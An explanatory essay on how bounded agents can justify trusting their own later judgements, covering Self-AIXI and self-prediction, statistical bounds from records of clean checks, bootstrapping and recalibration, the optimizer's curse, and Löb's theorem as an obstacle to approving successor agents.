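Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and it may not be worth doing. Savage suspected that any formal treatment of this problem would lead to an endless regress. To decide well, one would first have to decide how long to deliberate, and before that, how long to deliberate about that decision.

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that an agent can climb as many of these levels as it likes, provided that it ignores the time and effort spent thinking at the last one. Someone who spends ten minutes choosing a method for a computation that will take several hours can safely ignore those ten minutes. Icard objects that the time and effort aren't always negligible. A driver speeding toward a fork in the road shouldn't spend time working out whether to deliberate. Consulting decision theory is a form of deliberation, and according to the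 theory it is sometimes better not to deliberate, so no agent can consult it before every choice.

Icard's own solution is an automatic monitor that uses little computation and works more like a reflex than like reasoning. Before each step of deliberation, it selects either thinking or acting. If it selects thinking, the agent can think about anything, including how to think, and then the monitor runs again. The agent can therefore reach any level of reflection without starting from an infinitely high one.

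Icard tested a simple rule of this general kind in a simulation. The agents faced random decisions with payoffs between 0 and 100. Before choosing, they could draw samples from a model of the world, with a deduction from their score for each sample. Among agents that always drew the same number of samples, those that drew two or three did best, averaging 67.4. An agent that first looked up how many samples to draw in a five-line table, based only on the size of the deduction, averaged 68.5, even after a deduction equal to one extra sample for using the table.

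The rule worked well on average, but it gave the agent no way to recognise when a particular verdict was wrong. If the agent stopped to check a verdict, it would already have decided to think. So the regress ends in a judgement that the agent acts on without checking it in that case, and any grounds for relying on it must apply to judgements of that kind in general.

### Refining one's values

Thinking can also change how much an agent values its options. A theorem in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* covers an agent that distinguishes two versions of its best option, A, that it had previously treated as one. In the paper's example, an arborist and a baker disagree over a rare orange until they notice that "divide the orange" could mean giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker.

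The theorem rests on two assumptions. One is that the agent gives some chance to finding that the two versions differ in value. The other is a version of Reflection for values:

U₀(A) = E[q · u₁ + (1 − q) · u₂].

Here U₀(A) is the present utility of A, u₁ and u₂ are the utilities that the agent will assign to the two versions after thinking, and q is the probability it will then give to the first version if it does A. The equation means that the agent doesn't expect refinement to raise or lower the value of the option as a whole. Given these assumptions, refinement has a strictly positive expected value if the effort of refining doesn't reduce utility, because the agent can choose the better version instead of getting the average. If the effort of each refinement reduces utility by a fixed amount and the expected gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue until the next gain would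 be less than that amount.

Suppose a woman values a seaside holiday at 6. She could go to a quiet village or a busy resort. She expects that if she thinks about it, she will value one at 8 and the other at 4, but she doesn't know which. The average is still 6, but she can then choose the one she values at 8, so she expects to gain 2.

The assumption about averages doesn't guarantee that this gain is real. Suppose she believes that the two places would suit her equally well, and that thinking about them would only give her an arbitrary enthusiasm for one. She would still expect valuations of 8 and 4, so both assumptions would hold. The theorem would still give a gain of 2, because it measures her choice by her later valuations. In the paper, the theorem is meant for a different kind of change, in which an agent specifies more precisely the commitments it already has. An agent that relies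 on the theorem must therefore trust that its reflection will be of this kind.

### Predicting one's own next choices

If an agent can't work out what its best later choices would be, it can instead predict what it will do and value its present options accordingly. It then values a situation with history h at V^ζ instead of V*, where ζ is its prediction of its own behaviour:

V*(h) = max_a Q*(h, a)

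V^ζ(h) = Σ_a ζ(a | h) · Q^ζ(h, a)

In both cases, Q(h, a) is the expected reward from taking action a now plus the discounted value of the resulting situation. When the agent is behind the door and can see the clue, V* is 10 and V^ζ is 10q, where q is again the agent's credence that it will pick the full box.

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), build an idealised agent on the second definition. They start from AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, updates on its experience by Bayes' rule, and searches through all its possible future actions. Their agent, Self-AIXI, learns about its environment in the same way but replaces the search with predictions of its own future actions. It assigns probabilities to many policies it might be following and updates them on its own past actions. At each step it takes the action with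 the highest Q^ζ, so it optimises only its present action and predicts the later ones.

This can work because the action the agent takes is always at least as good, by its own estimate, as the behaviour it predicted. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.7 that it will follow the clue and 0.3 that it will go against it. It values the door at 7 and goes in. At the boxes, it compares 10 with 0 and takes the full box. This choice rules out the policy of going against the clue, so next time the agent will value the door at 10. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero do something similar when they train a network to predict the moves their own search selects. In small experiments by Catt and colleagues, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

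Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's over time if the agent's real policy is among those it considers and is "sensible off-policy". The second condition means, roughly, that the gap between the best achievable value and the value of continuing with the policy is not much larger after actions the agent doesn't take than after those it does. They conjecture that this condition holds except in some exotic cases.

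The first condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on the agent's predictions, which depend on the policies it considers. An ordinary program can't always predict itself, since it could be written to check the prediction and do the opposite. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult it. If a program does the opposite of whatever the oracle answers, the oracle answers at random, so the program is equally likely to do either and neither answer is wrong. The paper uses this oracle to construct a self-predicting agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent.

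A computer can approximate the oracle's answers ever more closely, but it can never determine how close it has come. The agents that use the oracle are still far from bounded. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies unbounded computation as the main limitation of reflective AIXI, a related agent.

### Trust that covers only the expected path

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, asks how much an agent like this must trust itself to do as well as full planning. The agent has a single probability distribution, ξ, over whole histories of its actions and observations. It makes decisions evidentially, meaning that it treats each possible action as evidence about what will follow, including what it will do later. Like Self-AIXI, it takes the action that looks best one step ahead. Call this policy π, and let ψ be the true environment. The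 self-trust assumption is that

ξ(h) ≥ (1 − δ) · ψ^π(h)

for every history h, where ψ^π(h) is the probability that h will occur if the agent follows π in ψ. In other words, the agent's beliefs are a mixture that gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the truth about its environment combined with the truth about how it chooses.

Wyeth claimed to prove that in a deterministic environment, making δ small enough brings the agent as close as one likes to Bayes-optimal planning. Wyeth has since added a note that the proof is broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He mentions a possible repair using a special kind of oracle but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

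In the two-box example, suppose the agent gives a probability of 0.999 to taking the sure prize, and 0.001 to going through the door and then picking the empty box. Conditional on going through the door, it is certain that it will pick the empty box, so it values the door at 0 and takes the prize. The self-trust assumption holds with δ equal to 0.001, because the agent does take the prize. But it would have picked the full box if it had gone in, so it gets 6 when it could have had 10. Making δ smaller doesn't help, because the assumption doesn't constrain the agent's beliefs about histories that its policy never produces.

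A stronger assumption that would avoid this is that the agent gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to its real way of choosing after every possible action, including those it doesn't expect to take. It would then value the door at no less than 10(1 − δ) and go through whenever δ was below 0.4, which matches the original threshold of 0.6 for q. If its beliefs are exactly right after every possible action, choosing one step ahead gives the same result as full planning. But to justify the stronger assumption, the agent would need grounds for trusting itself in situations it has so far avoided.

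Later work has made self-prediction more general without removing this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI has a model of itself but doesn't treat itself as part of its environment. The paper develops agents that do, and adds the reflective universal inductor, a second device that lets an agent include its real policy among those it considers. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, it makes surprisingly little difference whether an agent models itself separately or as part of the world, because the two kinds of belief give every history the same probability up to a constant factor. Either way, the agent is guaranteed to learn accurate predictions only for the histories that its own actions produce.

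### Distrust that prevents its own correction

An agent that distrusts itself may therefore never find out that its distrust was mistaken. Wyeth illustrates this with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. If it isn't sure enough that it will choose to swim, it stays on the shore and never discovers that it would have swum. The second condition in the Self-AIXI proof excludes such cases, but Wyeth objects that this condition essentially assumes the conclusion.

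The same thing happens to the self-predicting agent at the door if it starts with equal credence in following the clue and going against it. The door is then worth 5 to it, so it takes the 6. It would do this whichever policy it follows, so it learns nothing about its policy from taking the 6. Even if it repeats the choice a thousand times and conditionalises perfectly each time, its credences will stay the same. An overconfident agent that wrongly expects to pick the full box gets more evidence, because it goes through the door and finds the box empty.

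An agent that faces the choice repeatedly might go through the door just to learn how reliable it is. Suppose it thinks its chance of picking the full box is fixed but unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its first estimate of q is then ½. One success would raise this to ⅔ and the value of the door to about 6.67, while one failure would lower them to ⅓ and about 3.33. The first time it tries the door, it gives up 6 for an expected 5. If it will face the choice three times in all, the experiment isn't worthwhile, because starting with the door is worth about 17.8 in total, compared with 18 for taking the prize every time. With four choices the experiment is worthwhile, because starting with the door is worth about 24.3, compared with 24.

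But this calculation uses the first definition of value, V*, which assumes that the agent will respond sensibly to what it learns, by going back through the door after a success and returning to the prize after a failure. An agent that predicts it will keep taking the prize whatever happens gains nothing from the experiment and loses 1. So an agent can justify testing its judgement only if it has some trust in how it will use the results.

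One could instead build the agent to assume that it will carry out its plans, as AIXI does. Wyeth illustrates the drawback with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that plans like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, expecting to behave properly each time. A robot that predicts its own actions could learn to stay out, but the ability to learn this also leaves it open to the swimmer's mistake.

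Experiments are a poor remedy when a failure would be final. The agent at the door loses 6 if it picks the wrong box, but it can use what it has learned the next day. If the swimmer chooses to sink, it won't have another chance. It would need to learn how it behaves somewhere safer, such as the shallows, and then decide whether any of that applies to the open sea.

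## What a record of past judgements can show

Suppose the swimmer goes into the shallows twenty times and swims every time. This record of case checks can't confirm the choice she will face in the open sea, but it is evidence about how often choices of this kind go wrong. Statisticians have standard methods for weighing such evidence.

### From clean checks to an error rate

If each judgement has the same chance p of being wrong and the errors are independent, then n checks will all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to bound the rate of side effects when a small trial has found none. Their upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have a probability of only α:

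p_u = 1 − α^(1/n).

With α at 0.05, the bound is 13.9% after twenty clean checks and about 1% after three hundred. Ann should watch the biased coin if her chance of overreacting is below 1/7, or 14.3%, so twenty checks are just enough for her. The other decisions need more or fewer:

| Decision | Error rate it can tolerate | Clean checks that bring the 95% bound below it |
|---|---|---|
| The door, against a sure 6 | 40% | 6 |
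| Ann and the biased coin | 14.3% | 20 |
| The door, with a penalty of 20 for the bad box | 13.3% | 21 |
| Ten choices in a row | 5.0% for each choice | 59 |

The bound means that if the true error rate were above 13.9%, fewer than one record in twenty would be this clean. Ann needs a different figure, the probability that the next judgement is wrong. To get it, she has to start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates. If she thinks every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then by Laplace's rule of succession her chance of an error after n clean checks is 1/(n + 2). After twenty checks this is 1/22, or about 4.5%, and watching the coin is worth about 23 cents to her. Six clean checks would have been enough, since 1/8 is less than 1/7.

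The choice of prior matters a great deal when a record contains no errors. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) compare several priors that statisticians regard as neutral. One puts more weight than the uniform prior on rates near 0 and 1, and would lower Ann's figure from 1/22 to 1/42. Winkler and his colleagues recommend basing the prior on what one already knows instead. The uniform prior gives a 50% chance to a rate above one half, which few people would believe of a new drug or their own arithmetic.

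They also warn against using the upper bound to be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Setting the test's false-positive rate at its 95% upper bound gives her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gives about 5%, so the "conservative" figure made the result look less worrying. Similarly, an agent that takes the highest plausible value for its own error rate may stay outside the door when it should go in.

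All these figures hold only if the checks are representative of the judgements the agent will make later. A chess player can't learn much about her openings by checking twenty endgames. Rudolf Carnap (1945), in *On Inductive Logic*, calculates how much the variety of a record matters. In one example, a law has passed 100 tests, split evenly between two kinds of case. Its degree of confirmation is more than four times that of a law that has passed 200 tests, 198 of them on one kind.

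### Whether a record can show that no judgement will fail

Under the uniform prior, the probability that the next m judgements will all be right, after n clean checks, is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

If twenty checks have found no errors, a uniform prior on the error rate gives a probability of about 51% that the next twenty judgements will all be correct. For the next thousand, the probability is about 2%, and it falls towards zero as the number of judgements grows. The probability that no later judgement will ever fail is zero however long the record is, because the uniform prior gives no weight to an error rate of exactly zero.

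The philosopher C. D. Broad noticed this problem in 1918. He showed that if we treat every possible makeup of a population as equally likely, a general law stays improbable until we have examined nearly the whole population (recounted in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, 2015). On that assumption, an agent that will make 1,000 judgements would have to check 900 of them, without finding an error, to become 90% confident that all 1,000 were right.

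Carnap accepted the same consequence in his system of inductive logic, where a universal law has zero degree of confirmation in an infinite domain, but he thought people rarely need the law itself. When an engineer calls the laws of mechanics reliable, she means that her bridge won't be a counterexample, or that no bridge built in the next thousand years will be. Someone who has seen many white swans can predict the colour of the next one without first concluding that all swans are white.

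This is a good answer for an agent deciding whether to go through the door once, because only its next judgement needs to be right. It is less helpful for the thousand years of bridges because, by the formula above, a long unbroken run of correct judgements is likely only if the record is much longer than the run.

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys instead gave the law a positive prior probability of its own. Let c be the prior probability that the error rate is exactly zero, and spread the rest uniformly. An error rate of zero guarantees a clean record, whereas the uniform part gives n clean checks a probability of 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a zero error rate after n clean checks is

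c / (c + (1 − c)/(n + 1)).

If c is 0.1, twenty checks that find no error raise it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/21), or 0.7, and three hundred raise it to 0.97. The next judgement also becomes less likely to be wrong. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023), Haldane found in 1932 that with a prior of this kind, the chance of an exception after n checks shrinks in proportion to 1/n² instead of 1/n. After twenty checks, that chance is about 1.4%, compared with 4.5% under the uniform prior.

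Jaakko Hintikka and Ilkka Niiniluoto later developed systems of inductive logic in which universal laws can gain support. Sandy Zabell, in *Confirming universal generalizations* (1996), traces the failure of Carnap's methods to a single axiom, roughly that the probability of seeing a certain kind of case next depends only on how many cases one has seen and how many were of that kind. Holm (2013), in *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations*, keeps Carnap's framework but adds a rule for revising the inductive method as evidence comes in.

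Probability theory therefore allows a record to support a universal claim, but the resulting probability depends heavily on the prior. If c is 0.001, twenty clean checks raise the probability of a zero error rate to only 2%, and three hundred raise it to 23%. As *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) explains, Jeffreys reserved the extra prior weight for the possibility that some general rule makes the whole population alike. An agent might have grounds to suspect such a rule for a narrow task, such as comparing two short numbers by a fixed procedure, but it has much weaker grounds for supposing that nothing will ever impair its judgement.

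### Trust up to a certain stake

A finite record can still justify an agent in gathering information if a mistake wouldn't do too much harm. Suppose the information would be worth V to an agent certain of conditionalising, and a mistaken choice would lose at most G. Given Evidential Independence, a chance ε of error reduces the expected value of gathering the information by at most εG, so the agent should gather it if G/V is less than 1/ε. Under the uniform prior, 1/ε is n + 2 after n clean checks. Twenty clean checks justify gathering information when the greatest possible loss is less than 22 times what the information is worth, and three hundred justify it when the loss is less than 302 times as much. For Ann and the biased coin, the ratio is 7.

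The harmful bets in Neth's second theorem lie outside this range however long the record is. An agent certain that it will conditionalise would decline such a bet whatever it learned, so V is zero and any positive chance of error is too high. A clean record lowers that chance but does not remove it, even with Jeffreys's kind of prior, which leaves a 3% chance of a nonzero error rate after three hundred checks.

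Ordinary checks would also tend to miss the errors that these bets exploit, because a credence of 0.72 instead of 0.70 rarely changes a decision. To find the error, the agent would have to compare many such credences with what happened. It would need about 2,000 outcomes just to reduce the standard error to one percentage point.

### Checking a faculty with itself

The calculations so far assume that a check finds an error if there is one. But agents often have to check a judgement with the faculty that produced it, as Kramnik did when he overlooked the checkmate.

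The philosopher William Alston called an argument epistemically circular if someone has to rely on a source of belief to argue that the source is reliable. For example, a person might argue that her eyesight is good because whenever she has looked again, she has seen the same thing. Her conclusion isn't one of her premises, but she can't get the premises without trusting her eyes. Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the source really was reliable, but he recognised that a crystal-ball gazer could argue for the reliability of crystal balls in the same way.

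Jonathan Vogel's example of a driver called Roxanne shows how easily a record can show no errors when a source is checked only against itself. Roxanne has never tested her fuel gauge. Each time she looks, she sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right on this occasion. After enough looks, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and most agree that she has learned nothing about the gauge, though they disagree about where she goes wrong.

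Vogel used the case against reliabilism, which seems to permit every step if the gauge is accurate. Stewart Cohen argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can provide knowledge before one knows that it is reliable. But if a person must first know that a source is reliable, it is hard to see how she could begin to acquire knowledge. A default entitlement to rely on one's judgement, of the kind Hieronymi suggests, offers one solution. Roxanne could be entitled to use the gauge without being entitled to count its readings as evidence of its own accuracy.

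However that dispute is settled, probability theory can explain why Roxanne's record is worthless. Suppose an agent has error rate p, and a check catches a fraction d of its errors and never rejects a correct judgement. A judgement then passes with probability 1 − pd, so a clean record bounds pd instead of p. If the checks catch half of the agent's errors, twenty clean checks give a 95% upper bound of 27.8% on its error rate, and Ann would need 41 checks instead of 20. Roxanne's checks catch nothing, so d is zero and her record puts no bound on p.

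An agent can estimate d by planting known errors and counting how many its checks find, provided the planted errors resemble the natural ones. It can also use a check that fails for different reasons. In an example from David Christensen, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel for an extra fifty miles, then sees from her altimeter that she is at 10,500 feet. Lack of oxygen can impair reasoning at that height, and people rarely notice the impairment in themselves. Redoing the arithmetic won't help her much, but lack of oxygen doesn't affect the altimeter. She still has to trust herself to read it, but that is simpler than the calculation.

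### Recalibrating oneself

Once an agent has a believable record, it can use the record to correct its later judgements. Roush (2009), in *Second Guessing*, proposes a rule for this. Write PR for objective probability, and suppose the agent finds that it has credence n in a claim q and believes that such claims are true with probability z when it has that credence. Then

P(q | P(q) = n and PR(q | P(q) = n) = z) = z.

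The agent should move its credence from n to z. With a small added assumption, this rule follows from the Principal Principle, the principle that one's credence in a claim should match what one believes its objective probability to be. The weather forecaster Alice, whose 75% forecasts come true 70% of the time, should change them to 70%. The correction can also go upwards if the record shows underconfidence.

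A record of past judgements is more useful to a later self than a correction that only the present self knows about. Like Ann, someone who merely expects to be overconfident may have to avoid information. If she will also remember her record and apply Roush's rule to it, she can take in the information and then correct her judgement. But she must still trust her later self to do this.

Roush considers the worry that this self-correction would never end, since after moving from n to z, the agent could ask how reliable it is at credence z, and so on. She replies that the question is different at each step and needs its own evidence. Suppose an agent has made 300 judgements at 90% confidence, and 240 were right, so it moves to 80%. To correct that figure, it needs cases in which it started at 90% and then moved to 80%. If there are only ten, their success rate has a standard error of about 13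 percentage points. The agent should stop when it has no further evidence, and Roush suspects that this often happens after the first step.

The rule has met several objections:

- **It can contradict itself.** If an agent is certain, and right, that its credence is n, and is also certain of z, the rule requires its present credence to be both n and z. Roush therefore applies the rule only to agents without perfect knowledge of their own credences, and argues that rationality doesn't demand such knowledge.
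- **A coherent forecaster shouldn't need it.** A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cites a result of A. P. Dawid's from 1982. It implies that a forecaster must not revise because of a finite record that suggests miscalibration, however strong the suggestion, on pain of incoherence. The proposed reply is to give the forecaster explicit probabilities for its own reliability, so that the record becomes evidence about them.
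- **It may add nothing in the long run.** Conditionalising on enough ordinary evidence already leads to the truth, as Roush acknowledges in discussing a challenge from Teddy Seidenfeld. A bounded agent, however, has to act on the evidence it has so far.

None of these replies supplies the estimate z. Roush says the rule should help people whose beliefs about their own reliability are sound. An agent that got those beliefs the way Roxanne got hers would adjust its credences to the wrong figure.

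### Why the chosen plan disappoints

Even accurate, independent checks can mislead a planner if they cover all its estimates equally, because it acts only on the highest ones. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyse a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The highest estimate is still too high on average, because an option is more likely to be picked if its value is overestimated.

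Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v_i be the true value of option i and V_i its estimate. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

V_a − v_a ≥ V_a − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b.

The first step holds because b is truly at least as good as a, and the second because a's estimate is at least as high as b's. The last term is zero on average, so the first term is at least zero on average.

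If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 on average with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, the average overestimate with three options is 0.54 when the true values are −1, 0 and 1, and 0.21 when they are −2, 0 and 2. Positive correlation between the errors also reduces the overestimate.

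Suppose there are ten plans for what to do behind the door, each really worth 5, and the agent's errors in estimating their values have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan will seem to be worth 6.54 on average. About 82% of the time, it will seem better than the sure prize of 6, and the agent will give up 6 for 5. If the agent audits a random sample of its estimates, it will find that they are too high as often as they are too low. Only by auditing the plans it chose would it discover that it overestimates them by 1.54 on average.

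Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that picking the option with the highest estimate can be the right choice. The mistake is to use that estimate as the value of the decision. Backward induction makes this mistake at every choice node, so a bounded agent that solves a tree with noisy estimates will tend to overestimate the value of the whole tree. Good's theorem avoids the problem because it maximizes over expected utilities that already take full account of the evidence.

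Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior. If the true values of such plans have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, then the corrected estimate is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V_i − m).

In the example, the plans are all worth the same, so τ is zero, every corrected estimate is 5, and the agent takes the prize. If the plans' values instead varied around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten estimates would average about 7.18, but the plan with that estimate would be worth about 6.09 on average. The correction would halve each estimate's distance from 5, so the highest corrected estimate would also average about 6.09.

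The correction removes the bias only if the prior is right. If the agent assumed τ was 2 when it was really 1, it would still overrate its chosen plan by about 0.65. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from, and explores the alternative of choosing the plan whose value would stay acceptable across the widest range of errors.

A record of past judgements can provide some of the information the correction needs. The random audit that found no bias also shows the typical size of the errors, σ. The spread of the estimates across many similar plans depends on both τ and σ, so an agent that knows σ can work out τ. Gelman and two colleagues proposed a method of this kind, hierarchical Bayesian inference, in 2007. The method requires a set of similar decisions, which an agent facing something new may not have.

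Another approach is to choose an option using one set of data and estimate its value using another. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares several such corrections in simulated experiments and finds that none is always best. Taking the winner's estimate at face value works best when the options differ greatly, while a method that separates the two sets of data works best when they are similar. For the ten equal plans, a second, independent estimate of the chosen one would average 5. But if the agent bases the second estimate on the same mistaken view of the problem, it will repeat the error that made the plan look best.

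## Why a reasoner cannot prove its own soundness

Two theorems of mathematical logic imply that a consistent agent reasoning within a fixed formal theory containing basic arithmetic cannot prove that its later conclusions will all be true. Such a proof would cover infinitely many cases at once, as does the proof that the sum of any two even numbers is even. A record of correct judgements cannot replace it, because however long the record is, there is still some chance that a later judgement will be wrong.

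### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A formal theory consists of axioms and everything that follows from them by the rules of logic. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones, so a computer can check it line by line. A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can prove false statements.

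Arithmetic can describe proofs if one first assigns a number to every sentence and every list of sentences. Being a proof of a certain sentence then becomes a relation between two numbers. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* writes □A for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of A", or in short "A is provable". The box is a provability predicate. If T is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, or a stronger theory whose axioms a computer can recognise, the box obeys three rules:

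1. If T proves A, then T proves □A.
2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), where the arrow means "if … then".
3. T proves □A → □□A.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, announced in 1931, states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, expressed as the sentence "0 = 1 is not provable". Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The more serious consequence is that we can't justify a strong theory by proving its consistency in a weaker, safer theory contained in it, since the weaker theory can't prove anything the strong one can't. A still stronger theory might prove the original consistent, but that would hardly reassure anyone who doubted the original.

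### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. For any sentence A,

if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

The sentence □A → A means "if A is provable, then A is true". By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only when T also proves A.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares the proof to Curry's paradox, a trick argument that can seem to establish anything, such as the existence of Santa Claus. It uses a sentence S that reads "if S is true, there is a Santa Claus". Suppose S is true. Then there is a Santa Claus, by what S states. This reasoning shows that if S is true, there is a Santa Claus, which is exactly S. Therefore S is true, and there is a Santa Claus. Löb's proof uses "provable" in place of "true". A standard construction provides a sentence S for which T proves

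S ↔ (□S → A).

Now suppose that T proves □A → A. The rest takes five steps:

1. T proves S → (□S → A), so by rules 1 and 2 it proves □S → □(□S → A). By rule 2 again, it proves □S → (□□S → □A).
2. By rule 3, T proves □S → □□S. Together with step 1, this gives □S → □A.
3. T proves □A → A by assumption, so it proves □S → A.
4. The sentence □S → A is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. By rule 1, T proves □S. With step 3, this gives A.

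Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is the sentence 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which expresses T's consistency. By Löb's theorem, if T proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. A version of Löb's theorem also holds for agents that can only write proofs up to a certain length, so limits on time or memory don't exempt an agent from it.

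### A proof in hand and a proof still to come

An agent that has a proof of A can check each line and then believe A. Löb's theorem allows this kind of case check, but it rules out general trust, where the agent proves in advance that whatever it goes on to prove will be true.

For example, consider the sentence "if 3 × 5 = 35 is provable, then 3 × 5 = 35". If T is consistent, this is true, because 3 × 5 = 35 isn't provable. But T can't prove it, since by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 3 × 5 = 35. (Selector proofs, which deal with one possible proof at a time, are an attempt to recover some of what is missing.)

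This matters for planning because an agent usually has to commit itself before its later self has found any proofs. MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, studied this as a problem of Vingean reflection, where one can't predict what the later agent will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Arbital gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers couldn't predict its moves but had good grounds to believe it would try to win because they understood how it searched.

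Expected utility theory doesn't capture this kind of reasoning well, according to MIRI, so researchers there studied agents that rely on formal proofs. They thought it unlikely that real agents would act only on proofs, but considered proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. (Demski, in *Understanding Trust*, asks more generally which properties an agent would have no motive to change.)

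### Approving a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an agent that takes an action only after proving in a theory T that the action is safe. One of its possible actions is to build a successor, which will apply the same rule using a theory T′. The successor could also be the agent itself at a later time. To approve it, the agent reasons as follows:

1. It reads the successor's program and proves that the successor will take an action only after proving in T′ that the action is safe.
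2. So for every action a, if the successor takes a, then "a is safe" is provable in T′.
3. The agent needs to conclude that for every action a, if the successor takes a, then a is safe.

To get from step 2 to step 3, T must prove that if "a is safe" is provable in T′, then a is safe. If T consists of T′ plus an axiom that T′ is sound, T can prove this easily, and the agent can approve the successor without knowing what it will do. If T′ is the same theory as T, the agent faces the Löbian obstacle, because by Löb's theorem T would have to prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

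A variant of the two-box example shows how this obstacle can make an agent settle for a smaller prize. Suppose the left box holds the 10 if a certain distant digit of π is even, and the right box holds it if the digit is odd. The agent has no time to calculate the digit while it is outside the door, but its later self will, and will open a box as soon as it finds a proof in T that the box is full. To prove that the door is worth 10, the agent needs T to prove "if it is provable that the left box is full, then it is full", and the same for the right box. But then T would prove that both boxes are full, when only one is. A consistent agent that acts only on proofs will therefore take the sure prize of 6, even if its later self would have found the 10.

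Löb's theorem applies here because the later self may use any proof it can find, as a bounded agent would often want it to. If the later self had to calculate the digit by one known procedure, the agent could prove that procedure correct, as programmers routinely do for particular programs, and go through the door.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version of this problem with expected utilities. An agent has a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes an alternative only if the component supplies a valid proof that the alternative's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent can check each proof, so it doesn't need to trust the component. But if the alternative is to create a new agent of the same design, the old agent must show that the new agent's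 proofs will also be right. If the agent's theory T could show this about itself, T would also prove that every action is at least as good as the new agent's default, so that default would be the worst action available.

The obstacle also affects an agent's use of its past work. The forum post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written after a workshop at MIRI, describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem but, being short of memory, writes only the result in a notebook. A week later it can show that it must have proved the theorem, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true without finding the proof again. An agent that demands proof of its future safety also can't approve carrying on as it is, and many such agents would choose to destroy themselves.

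### How trust runs out along a chain

The simplest way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard theory of sets. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that T₀ is sound, let T₂ add the soundness of T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven steps, the successor uses T₀ and can't approve another by the same argument.

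Starting with a stronger theory doesn't help for long. An agent could use a theory that includes every Tₙ, but its first successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, and only finitely many successors could follow. Each successor can also prove less than its predecessor. For instance, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ itself doesn't prove. An agent usually relies on its later self because it expects that self to reason better, so a plan that requires the later self to use a weaker theory is unattractive.

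### Putting a task off for ever

An agent cannot consistently assume its own soundness either, because by Löb's theorem a theory with an axiom asserting its own soundness is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use the procrastination paradox to show that the mistake of assuming one's own soundness has little to do with the details of formal proofs.

An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, in which case it will face the same choice tomorrow. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it is fine to wait. The agent repeats this reasoning every day and never presses the button.

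An agent that uses ZFC and can't prove ZFC sound avoids this mistake. It can't show that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that any good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

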